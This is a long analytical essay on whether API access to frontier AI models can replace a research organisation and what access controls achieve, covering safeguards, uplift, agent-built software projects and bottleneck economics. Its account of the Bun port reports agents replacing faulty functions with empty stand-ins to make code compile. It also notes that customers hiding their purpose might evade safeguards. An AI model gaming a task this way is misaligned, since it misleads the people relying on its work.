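# Frontier AI through an API: can remote access replace a research organisation, and what can controls on access achieve?

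## What an API gives its users and what it keeps back

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The American developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rarely give customers copies of their frontier models. They run the models on machines they own or rent, and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model over a network. A customer may be a student, a bank, a security firm or a government ministry.

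A customer with API access to a model may be able to buy work that used to require a research staff, though informed people disagree about how much of it. Because every call passes through the provider, the provider (or a government that gives it orders) can decide who gets this help. How much power that gives them depends on how valuable the help is and how easily someone who loses access can find a substitute.

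### A request and its reply

To make a call, the customer's software sends the provider a block of text and a secret key that identifies the account. The text may be a question, a scientific paper or ten thousand lines of code. The provider's software splits it into tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and passes them to chips that hold the model's weights. Weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it without the developer. The chips compute a probability for every possible next token from the weights and the text, select one, add it to the text and repeat until the reply is complete. The provider then sends the reply back over the network, while the weights remain on the chips.

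Other programs run before and after this computation. Classifiers, usually smaller models trained to recognise dangerous material, can screen the request and the reply, and a log records both. Anthropic's Mythos models are the versions of Claude with the fewest restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. For these models, Anthropic keeps the data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, according to its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The same page lists prices of $8 per million tokens the customer sends and $40 per million the model writes. A million tokens is very roughly 750,000 English words.

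The customer also does not receive everything the model produces. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text is useful for training a competing model. Anthropic now prevents API customers from editing the earlier part of a conversation to extract this reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

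### From one reply to a long task

A model can also reply with a tool call, a short instruction in a fixed format that names a program to run and its inputs. The customer's software runs the program, such as a database search, a compiler or a network scanner, and sends the output back in the next request. An agent is a model run in this kind of loop to carry out a task with many steps. Providers host some tools themselves, but an agent can generally work only with the equipment and accounts that the customer has connected to it.

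In the simplest form of the loop, the model retains nothing between requests, so the software must resend the whole history at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the 200th request carries 400,000 tokens and all 200 together carry about 40 million. At Anthropic's price, reading them costs roughly $320, while writing costs $4 if the model produces 500 tokens a step. Providers reduce the bill by storing the repeated part. During introductory pricing for Gemini 4 Carbon, its strongest model, Google charged 95% less for stored input, according to Business Today's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon now available*. Even without a discount, the run costs less than a day's pay for an American software engineer, though the 200 steps may not achieve anything.

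Developers report much longer runs than this. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said that his teams had seen Carbon work for days on a single engineering problem (Hindustan Times, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*). Anthropic reported that about 1,000 agents had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem within 30 hours, with limited human intervention (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2*, 2026). To formalise a proof is to rewrite it in a language that a computer can check line by line. Both companies were describing their own products, and most research can't be checked the way the proof was, with a program able to reject each faulty step as soon as an agent wrote it.

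### Use and possession

A customer who uses a model through an API is in a much weaker position than someone who has its weights, because the provider can refuse the customer, slow the service, monitor use, filter answers or close the account.

A test by Anthropic gives an unusually clear example of how refusals can depend on who the customer is. Anthropic ran the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, on ten challenges that require multistage cyber operations, with the safeguards set for customers at different levels of vetting. The model had five attempts at each challenge under each setting. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results. For an ordinary customer, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. For a customer approved for defensive work, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the model completed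 the other four. For a customer approved to run simulated attacks, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The test was small and Anthropic ran it itself, and a customer who disguised the purpose of the work might have got further than these figures suggest.

Filtering can be less visible than a refusal. Help Net Security reports that when Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's general-release model, blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, the customer gets an answer from an older model instead. The safeguards also check for patterns across many requests, since a harmful project can be made up of requests that each look innocent. A provider can also end the service altogether. Anthropic's Mythos page still displays two old notices. In one, the company apologises to customers because Mythos 5 is unavailable. In the other, it announces that export controls on the model have been lifted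 and that a set of US organisations can use it again.

None of these measures works on someone who holds the weights. A private copy runs without the provider's classifiers or log, and nobody can recall it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* adds that a holder can modify the model for malicious purposes or study it to build a competing system. The holder does need hardware, and the largest models need a great deal of it. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download and run, gives every user the same freedom, but they must pay for the hardware.

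Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) was the first full statement of the case for keeping models behind an interface, written when hosted models did little more than return text. Shevlane proposed that developers, rather than either publishing a model or hiding it, should let people use it remotely under restrictions. This requires two sorts of control. Use controls determine who may call the model, how often and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction prevent users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. Without this second sort, use controls are worth little, because a user who can make an unrestricted copy has no reason to obey the restrictions on the original.

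Shevlane also considered the objection that such a system would centralise power in the hands of AI developers. That objection looks stronger now. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how advantage in cybersecurity used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, whereas AI companies now help decide which defenders may use the most advanced tools.

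### What a research organisation does

Whether an API can replace a research organisation depends on what the organisation does, and answering questions is a small part of that. The table below shows how far an API can provide each of eight of its functions.

| Function | Can it travel? | What the customer must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | In part | Goals, and the authority to commit people and money to them |
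| Knowing the literature | Mostly | Unpublished, proprietary and secret work |
| Skilled labour | Yes, for work on a computer | Hands-on work and the skill that comes from practice |
| Equipment and materials | No | All of it, including samples and test sites |
| Coordination | Yes among agents, in part among people | Management of staff, suppliers and partners |
| Checking results | Where a program can do the checking | Experiments, and experts who know the system |
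| Money | No | A budget, though fees can replace some salaries |
| Secrecy | No | Protection from the provider as well as from outsiders |

The right-hand column lists the project's complements, which are the things it needs besides the model's work, such as equipment, materials, data, hands-on skill and people who can check results. A cheaper model does not supply them. It can make them scarcer relative to demand, because a team that generates ten times as many candidate results has ten times as many to check.

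Something similar has already happened in software security. Booz Allen, an American consultancy and government contractor, said that one of its analysts used an early Mythos model to review eight live systems, with 138 code repositories between them, in 12 days. Reviews of that size had previously taken a larger team several months. The unwire.hk article that reports this, *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), also relays Anthropic's warning that verification is likely to become the bottleneck as models find more flaws, and that IT managers should set aside more staff for it. People who know the system must still confirm each flaw and approve each repair. Booz Allen's comparison rests on its own recollection of earlier projects rather than on a controlled trial, but it indicates that the model took over the searching while staff continued to do the checking.

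An API customer has less secrecy than an organisation that works alone, because its requests reveal what it is working on, what it doesn't know and where it is stuck. Anthropic is introducing an option that keeps prompts and replies on the customer's own infrastructure, but Anthropic's automated monitoring still processes them. A company may find that acceptable, but a foreign weapons programme probably would not unless it could hide its identity.

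### Uplift, and why the baseline matters

The usual measure of what a model contributes is uplift: how much more a user achieves with a model than with the best other help available to that user. Where the outcome is success or failure, it can be written as a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the best alternative)

A claim about uplift is close to meaningless without a baseline, because the size of the uplift depends on what help the user could get elsewhere. In an invented example, a user has a 5% chance of completing a task with no help, 15% with a search engine, 25% with an open-weight model and 30% with the best hosted model. The hosted model adds 25 percentage points compared with no help, but only five compared with the open-weight model. If the same user could hire experts who succeed 60% of the time, the hosted model would add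 nothing to the chance of success, though it might still be faster or cheaper.

How much a policymaker can achieve by controlling access depends on how much better the model is than whatever the user could turn to after losing it. In the invented case, a government that cuts the user off removes five points of capability and leaves the other 25.

Real figures of this sort are rare, but Help Net Security's account of Mythos 5.2 includes one. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had escaped every other frontier model the firm tested. At least one other model had found each of the rest, so a customer who already had access to all those models would gain only a sixth of the bugs from Mythos, while a customer with no AI tools would gain all of them. The claim reached the public through the vendor, and it leaves out any bugs that the other models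 found and Mythos missed, so the true advantage over those models may be smaller.

The baseline also differs between users, and arguments about AI and research often go wrong because they switch between three kinds of user without saying so. A novice has no training in the field and would otherwise use a search engine or a free model. The main difficulty is that a novice can't tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. A small skilled group has the training to frame a problem and judge the results, but too few people to do all the work. Without a model it would have to hire or take longer, and it most lacks the kind of labour that can be supplied over a network. A state programme already has experts and laboratories. A hosted model has to improve on those experts and on any models available within the country, and the state runs the risk that a foreign company will read its requests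 or stop answering them.

Just Security warns that, as capabilities mature, an adversary with access to a public model would gain an "on-demand technical consultant" able to refine designs and troubleshoot problems. That description is fair, but the service is far more valuable to some of these users than to others. A consultant is most useful to a client who can understand the advice, has the means to act on it, and does not already employ equally good consultants.

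### Who can call what in late 2026

Anyone who pays can use the most widely available frontier models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the general public on 9 November. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cybersecurity companies in late October, then opened it to paying API customers and top-tier subscribers in November, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*.

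Vetted organisations can use models that other API customers cannot. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offers it to approved security teams and life scientists. Since 30 November, verified public-sector cyber defenders in the United States have been able to use it in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for American government work, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). OpenAI's equivalent is GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI released it to a small group of customers on 5 November and planned to extend access over the following weeks to everyone approved for its most permissive security tier.

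Outside the restricted subjects, the public may lose very little. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks for agents, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. A biologist would see a much larger difference, because Fable blocks most biology research.

Even vetted customers do not get every capability. When Anthropic trained the model behind Fable and Mythos, it limited the model's progress in some skills that could accelerate AI development, such as improving the architecture of language models. Help Net Security reports that the model performs about as well in those areas as the older Opus 5.5. The limit is in the weights, so customers cannot avoid it by qualifying for a less restricted version.

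Laboratories also withhold some models, temporarily or permanently. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model, which had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, while offering vetted defenders a less restricted version of an earlier model. By November, Astra's scores were appearing in competitors' comparison tables. Some outsiders get access to models before release. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* describes an OpenAI programme that supplies unreleased models to companies and governments for defensive work. Just Security notes that laboratory employees may be using models that are more capable than the public ones and do not yet have their safeguards.

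## The view that access can stand in for a research organisation

The companies that sell frontier models have made some of the largest claims about what those models can replace. The best known is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the benefits he expected from "powerful AI". He meant a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to do anything a person can do remotely, including ordering materials and directing experiments. It would complete tasks of several weeks alone, "in the way a smart employee would", asking questions where necessary. The hardware used to train it could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has described a similar goal, "a whole research lab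 in a data center", according to Will Douglas Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026).

Both men were describing systems they hoped to build. Amodei repeated his definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, where he wrote that powerful AI might be only a year or two away but could be much further off. He asked readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing around 2027. If they simply followed instructions, he wrote, they would be "a country of mercenaries", and terrorists might use some of them to become far more destructive. An API customer is much like someone who hires mercenaries, since the customer gets the help without having to train or own the model.

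What Amodei and OpenAI have written makes it easy to argue that a customer with an API key can do without a research organisation, though neither makes that argument explicitly.

### The argument from scarce labour

The argument assumes that research lacks talented people more than anything else. Amodei defends this for biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as CRISPR gene editing, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often with many more talented, creative researchers. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than a long random search. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. The successful projects were often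 small and poorly funded, so money was probably not the main constraint. This is one former biologist's reading of history, and it draws on discoveries that succeeded, so it doesn't show how many equally talented people searched for just as long and found nothing.

A model supplies skilled labour on demand. An employer may spend months finding a specialist, who may then leave, whereas a customer can start an agent in seconds and stop paying when the work ends. The best evidence that models can do skilled work comes from programming. Amodei wrote in January that some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. *Anthropic's warning to the world* (Axios, 2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. By June, Amodei claimed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models wrote most of the code at major AI companies,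 four years after they could barely write a coherent line. But a company where AI writes 90% of the code has not automated 90% of its engineering, because engineers also spend time deciding what to build and whether to accept the code.

Customers can also run many copies of a model at once. A customer can start 60 agents on a Monday and stop them a fortnight later, which no organisation could do with 60 engineers. OpenAI already works this way to some extent. It reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, though eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures work handed to agents, not researchers replaced.

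Access can be expensive, although the view's supporters take its price to be small beside a salary. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at API prices, and a tenth of its researchers were using more than $7,000. If those are working days, that comes to about $150,000 over a 250-day year for the median researcher and at least $1.75 million for each of the heavier users. An outside customer who worked like this would pay as much as it costs to employ another person, or several. The supporters' argument depends on a given piece of work costing less when a model does it. That can be true while total spending rises, because researchers ask for more work when it costs less.

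If all this holds, a company with a dozen employees, or a ministry with no history of technical work, could rent AI to take on projects that used to require recruiting and managing hundreds of specialists. The strongest form of the view extends to laboratory science. Amodei expects AI to act as a "virtual biologist" that invents methods and runs experiments, rather than only analysing biologists' data. It would run the experiments by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people what to do, as a senior scientist instructs graduate students.

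Amodei thinks research needs more than intelligence. He compares research to an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. He lists other things that can limit a project, including the speed at which cells and animals grow, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, legal and social constraints, and the laws of physics. He expects these to hold AI back considerably at first, but thinks it would find ways round many of them over time, for example by developing tests on cells that replace experiments on live animals. His version of the view therefore depends on how quickly AI can get round these limits, and he gives no firm estimate.

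### The cost of a confirmed result

Models often fail at difficult tasks, so the price of an attempt is a poor guide to the price of a result. A simple formula gives a better one:

expected cost per confirmed result = (c + v) / p

Here c is the cost of one attempt, v is the cost of checking it, and p is the probability that it succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a customer needs 1/p attempts on average to get one success. The customer has to check each one, since nobody knows in advance which will succeed.

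Suppose each attempt by a model costs $20 and one in 50 succeeds. If a program can check each attempt at almost no cost, a confirmed result costs $20 × 50 = $1,000. With the same model at the same price, a confirmed result costs $520 × 50 = $26,000 if each attempt takes $500 of an expert's time to check.

In the more expensive case, checking accounts for 96% of the bill. Halving the model's price would save $500 of the $26,000. Halving the expert's time would save $12,500, and doubling the success rate would save $13,000. For a customer in this position, a model's reliability matters much more than its price per token.

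Even an imperfect automatic check can greatly reduce the cost of expert review. Suppose a program passes every successful attempt and catches 99% of the failures. If one of 50 attempts succeeds, the program would pass that one and, on average, about half a failure. Having an expert examine only these would add roughly $750 to the $1,000 spent on attempts, compared with a total of $26,000 if the expert examined all 50. But about a third of the results the program passed would be wrong, because failures far outnumber successes, so a customer who skipped the expert would often be relying on a failed attempt.

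The formula leaves out the cost of building the check, which can be the hardest part of the project. It also assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success. If the model lacks an ability the task requires, every attempt fails for the same reason, and running more doesn't help.

The case for replacing research staff with API access is therefore strongest where results can be checked quickly and reliably. Much of software qualifies, because a computer can compile a program and test it in minutes. Formal mathematics also qualifies, as does some of the search for security flaws, where a crash is easy to detect, but an idea for a new drug can't be checked this way.

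### Two large software projects

The two best-documented examples both come from inside Anthropic. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a popular set of tools for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. The figures in the table come from these two accounts.

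| | Bun port | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Translate an existing program from Zig to Rust | Write a new program in Rust |
| Model | Claude Fable 5, before release | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Size | 535,496 lines of original code | 100,000 lines of new code |
| Time | 11 days | Two weeks |
| Agents | Up to 64 at once, in about 50 workflows | 16 at once, over nearly 2,000 sessions |
| Cost at API prices | About $165,000 | Just under $20,000 |
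| Human role | One engineer planned the work, watched it and corrected the process | One researcher built the tests and the working environment |
| Ready-made | The original program and its test suite | Public test suites and GCC, an established C compiler |

Sumner, who created Bun, wanted to leave Zig because it makes programmers manage memory by hand, and mistakes were causing leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of those mistakes before the program can run. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express each common pattern of the Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. One agent translated a file, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections.

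According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, but none of the new code worked at that point. Much of the remaining time went on fixing some 16,000 compiler errors and then failing tests. This work suited agents very well, because each error message defined a small task whose completion could be checked automatically. Bun's test suite makes over a million checks. It is written in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so it worked on the Rust version as it had on the original.

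Sumner still had to manage a team, although he did not have to recruit one. Soon after the full run began, agents sharing the same files ran commands that interfered with one another's work, and he had to forbid those commands. Later, when he asked the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced some of the faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He dealt with such problems as a manager would, by changing the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code himself. This required someone who could see that an empty function was a way of avoiding the task.

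Sumner estimates that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year to do the same work. On that estimate, the port cost $55,000 for each engineer-year it replaced, well below what an experienced American engineer earns. But the estimate is his own, and Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025. He also says that his team would never have spent a year on the port by hand and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. The model therefore made a new project possible rather than saving Bun three salaries, and that may be the more important effect of cheap labour.

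The bill would have been much larger without discounts for stored text. About 92% of the tokens were stored input that the agents reread as they worked.

The finished port passed the whole test suite, with no tests skipped or deleted. Users and developers later found 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since repaired. Several came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. A million automatic checks had missed one such fault, in which a necessary step sat inside a check that Zig always runs. Rust removes that kind of check from the released version of a program, so the step ran only in development.

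Some outside evidence suggests that the port works in practice. Simon Willison (2026), a developer who writes independently about AI, searched his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun. Anthropic had evidently trusted the new version enough to ship it in a widely used product.

Carlini's compiler was a harder test, since the agents had no original to translate and no internet access. He ran each agent in a loop, so that it chose a new task whenever it finished one. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, which stopped the others from taking it. No agent was in charge. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment, because agents will solve whatever problem the tests pose. He concluded that the tests had to be "nearly perfect".

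He also found that extra agents are useless when the work can't be divided. At first there were hundreds of failing tests, and each agent could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was effectively one enormous task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an existing compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and giving the rest to the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to involve the new compiler's files, and further rounds could narrow it down. The agents could then work efficiently on different bugs, but they needed a finished compiler to do so.

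The resulting compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It still could not replace GCC, because its code ran less efficiently than the code GCC produces with every optimisation switched off, and new features frequently broke old ones. One component, needed to start Linux on ordinary PC processors, had to fit within 32 kilobytes, but the agents' version took up more than 60, so the compiler used GCC for that component. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, without full success. More attempts do not help with failures like these, but a better model might. Opus 4.5, the previous version, could produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but not one that could compile any large real project. Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.6.

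Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language and the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to Willison's (2026) summary in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner concluded that AI has automated the implementation of software, which makes design and stewardship more important. He also expects AI to translate code between languages routinely. These views fit both projects, in which someone had already decided what a correct program should do and written much of it down in tests, and the agents did the implementation work.

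The customers were also unusual. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself over a year, and he used a model that the public could not yet buy. Carlini had given the same compiler project to a succession of earlier Claude models, so he knew where they tended to fail. Both worked for the company that made the model. Their results are good evidence that one expert can now direct work that used to need a team, when the program is well specified, but they are much weaker evidence of what a customer without that expertise would get for the same money.

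## The view that remote users gain far less than the models can do

Sceptics of uplift accept that models can do a great deal of skilled work. They argue that most projects are held up by a lack of other inputs, which a model does not supply, so a customer who rents a very capable model may gain little from it. The Bun port and the C compiler are also consistent with this view, because the experts who ran those projects lacked only labour.

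### One slow part can hold back the whole

The arithmetic behind this view comes from computing, where engineers call it Amdahl's law. Suppose a model speeds up a share s of the work on a project by a factor of k, and the rest takes as long as before. Then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

A 50-week project might consist of 40 weeks of work at a computer and ten weeks of waiting for parts, running physical tests and getting approval, so that s = 0.8. A model that works ten times as fast as the staff cuts the 40 weeks to four. The other ten weeks remain, so the project takes 14 weeks and the speed-up is about 3.6. A model 100 times as fast would save less than four more weeks. Even an instantaneous model couldn't bring the project below ten weeks, so the speed-up can't exceed five.

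At that point the customer gains more if the model helps with more of the work than if it gets faster. If the original model could also speed up half of the remaining ten weeks of work, the project would take 9.5 weeks. With an instantaneous model that helped only at the computer, it would take ten.

The formula can underestimate or overestimate the speed-up. It assumes that the parts of a project follow one another and that nobody redesigns the project to need less of the slow part. Amodei expects AI to make that kind of change by finding substitutes for animal experiments. The formula also ignores any new work that the model creates. If the agents' output needs three extra weeks of checking, the 14 weeks become 17 and the speed-up falls to 2.9.

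### Skill that nobody has written down

Some complements are easy to list, such as a centrifuge or a budget. Others are tacit knowledge, which people have not put fully into words and perhaps cannot, such as how to ride a bicycle. People pass on tacit knowledge by working together, or acquire it by trial and error, whereas explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, copied and sent anywhere. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) examined how much tacit knowledge matters even where the science is public.

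The article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on the history of the first atomic bomb, the records of later nuclear programmes, and interviews with nearly 50 current and former members of weapons laboratories. In its most striking case, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945, with measurements and a detailed description. The Soviet designers who set out to copy it included some of Europe's best physicists and had Stalin's full support, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge in their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that much of the effort went into producing plutonium in a country devastated by war. The four years therefore cannot be attributed to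 missing skill alone.

The United States later came closer to testing the effect of missing skill, though unintentionally, when it set up a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952. The designers there could read everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed, one so badly that it left the test tower standing. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, attributes the failures partly to inexperience and partly to the designers' wish to try unfamiliar designs and materials. He adds that American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 people with that level of judgement.

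An API delivers text, images and instructions to machines, all of which are explicit. Its customers are in roughly the same position as the Soviet designers who had Fuchs's description, except that the customers can ask questions. This limit matters much less for programming, because the agent does the work itself and doesn't have to teach anyone how.

MacKenzie and Spinardi were careful about how much their evidence proved, because a newcomer knows from earlier programmes that a bomb is possible, can bring skills from civilian nuclear power, and might find a simpler route to a crude weapon. Dennis thinks a lack of tacit knowledge probably would not stop a programme, but would make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. This claim about delay is easier to defend than the claim that written help is useless.

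Biological weapons programmes have had similar trouble. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, found that expertise and organisation constrained small efforts, such as those of South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, as they had large ones. In a later book of the same name, based partly on interviews with veterans of the American and Soviet programmes, Ouagrham-Gormley concluded that such work rarely met expectations, however much a state invested. Covert programmes did especially badly because secrecy kept knowledge from spreading among the people who needed it. A hosted model might ease that problem, since a member of a secret group could ask it questions that would be dangerous to put to an outside expert, but the group would risk the provider noticing.

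### Being able to use the help

Management scholars reached a similar conclusion about ordinary companies. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, so a firm's own research both produces discoveries and helps it use other people's. If they are right, a company that replaces its researchers with an API may lose the people who could tell which of the model's answers were useful.

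The evidence from programming is mixed. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 developers. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones. The data stop at the end of 2024, before coding agents became common. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed developers at a single software company into the period when agents were in use and found similar gains across engineering grades. This may be because a junior engineer in a good company can rely on colleagues' judgement, which a novice working alone can't do.

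Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation must change to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both, so few countries have mastered them. Suicide bombing costs little, but some long-established armed groups never adopted it, which Horowitz attributed to the changes it would have required in how they recruited, trained and fought. Renting a model makes technical labour much cheaper but doesn't make an organisation any easier to change. By Horowitz's reasoning, a small new group might adapt faster than an old ministry.

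Rebecca Slayton applied the organisational argument to cyber operations in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017). She argued that the balance between attack and defence depends on what each side is trying to do and how well it manages complex technology, whereas many analysts assume that attackers have the advantage. Her main case was Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's uranium centrifuges. She estimated that it probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it set the Iranian programme back by less than three months. The attackers had to break into computers, which was the easier part, and also learn how Iran ran its centrifuges, including how it controlled their pressure. Engineers generally do not keep that kind of knowledge on a computer, so human spies had to collect it.

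A reviewer for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, objected that Stuxnet was probably an outlier and a poor basis for a general theory, but agreed that the talent and skill of the people involved deserved more attention.

Slayton's accounting can also support the other side. She found that both attacker and defender spent more on skilled labour than on technology. The labour came from hackers, system administrators and nuclear engineers, and a model can now do some of the hackers' work for a small fraction of their pay. But a model can't recruit an informant in an enrichment plant, so cheap models should change the cost of stealing data much more than the cost of precise physical sabotage.

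### What happened to programmers' output

The sceptics' view should be hardest to defend for software, because so much of the work takes place on a computer. Two large studies from 2026 compare the extra code developers write with the amount that gets through the later stages of development.

He and colleagues studied a mid-sized company that gave its engineers commercial AI coding tools with no limit on use. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their output within a year. The measure was pull requests, packages of changes that a developer submits for others to review and merge into the main program. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

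The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Some of that rise reflects changes that affected everyone in the company. To separate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues whose use of AI did not change in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. Starting to use the tools accounted for only about 12%, and the rest came as developers used them more.

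Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, but neither estimate was statistically reliable. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that builds up over time. They also consider the company close to an ideal case, so other firms should expect smaller gains.

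Tool use rose much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Adoption raised output by 44% in software projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the researchers could not distinguish the 12% from zero.

Meanwhile, the backlog shifted to reviewers. The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and its pool of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, though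 this measure would miss code that works today but will be hard to maintain in three years.

Evidence on review from other organisations is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed 224 organisations and found that humans typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysts weighted the figures by contributor, so a few heavy users may explain it.

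A pull request still needs further work before it becomes a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 individual developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group was less likely to be using the same tools privately. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that finish a task alone.

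Judging by the comparison, developers who had adopted all three wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) and submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases (packaged versions that people can install). The gain a customer measured would therefore depend on whether they counted commits or releases.

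The researchers also looked at four large app stores. New apps had become more common in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. Either the extra apps were poor or people had not found them yet, and the data don't show which. The data also don't cover software that companies write for internal use, which can be valuable without being published.

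Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a more general version of the bottleneck formula. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and people's effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage rises by a factor of:

(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how heavily the later stage depends on output from the earlier one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of that output can make up for a shortage of human effort. When σ is 0.5, the equation has the same form as the simple formula, with θ in place of s and A in place of k. The researchers estimate that σ is 0.25 for software, so extra code is a poor substitute for review and judgement. With θ at 0.8 and a tenfold gain at the earlier stage, the later stage gains only about 1.7 times, compared with 3.6 under the simple formula, and no amount of extra code could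 raise the gain above 1.71. Developers can use the time they save on writing code to review it, so the result describes a team that hasn't yet reorganised.

### Bottlenecks can move

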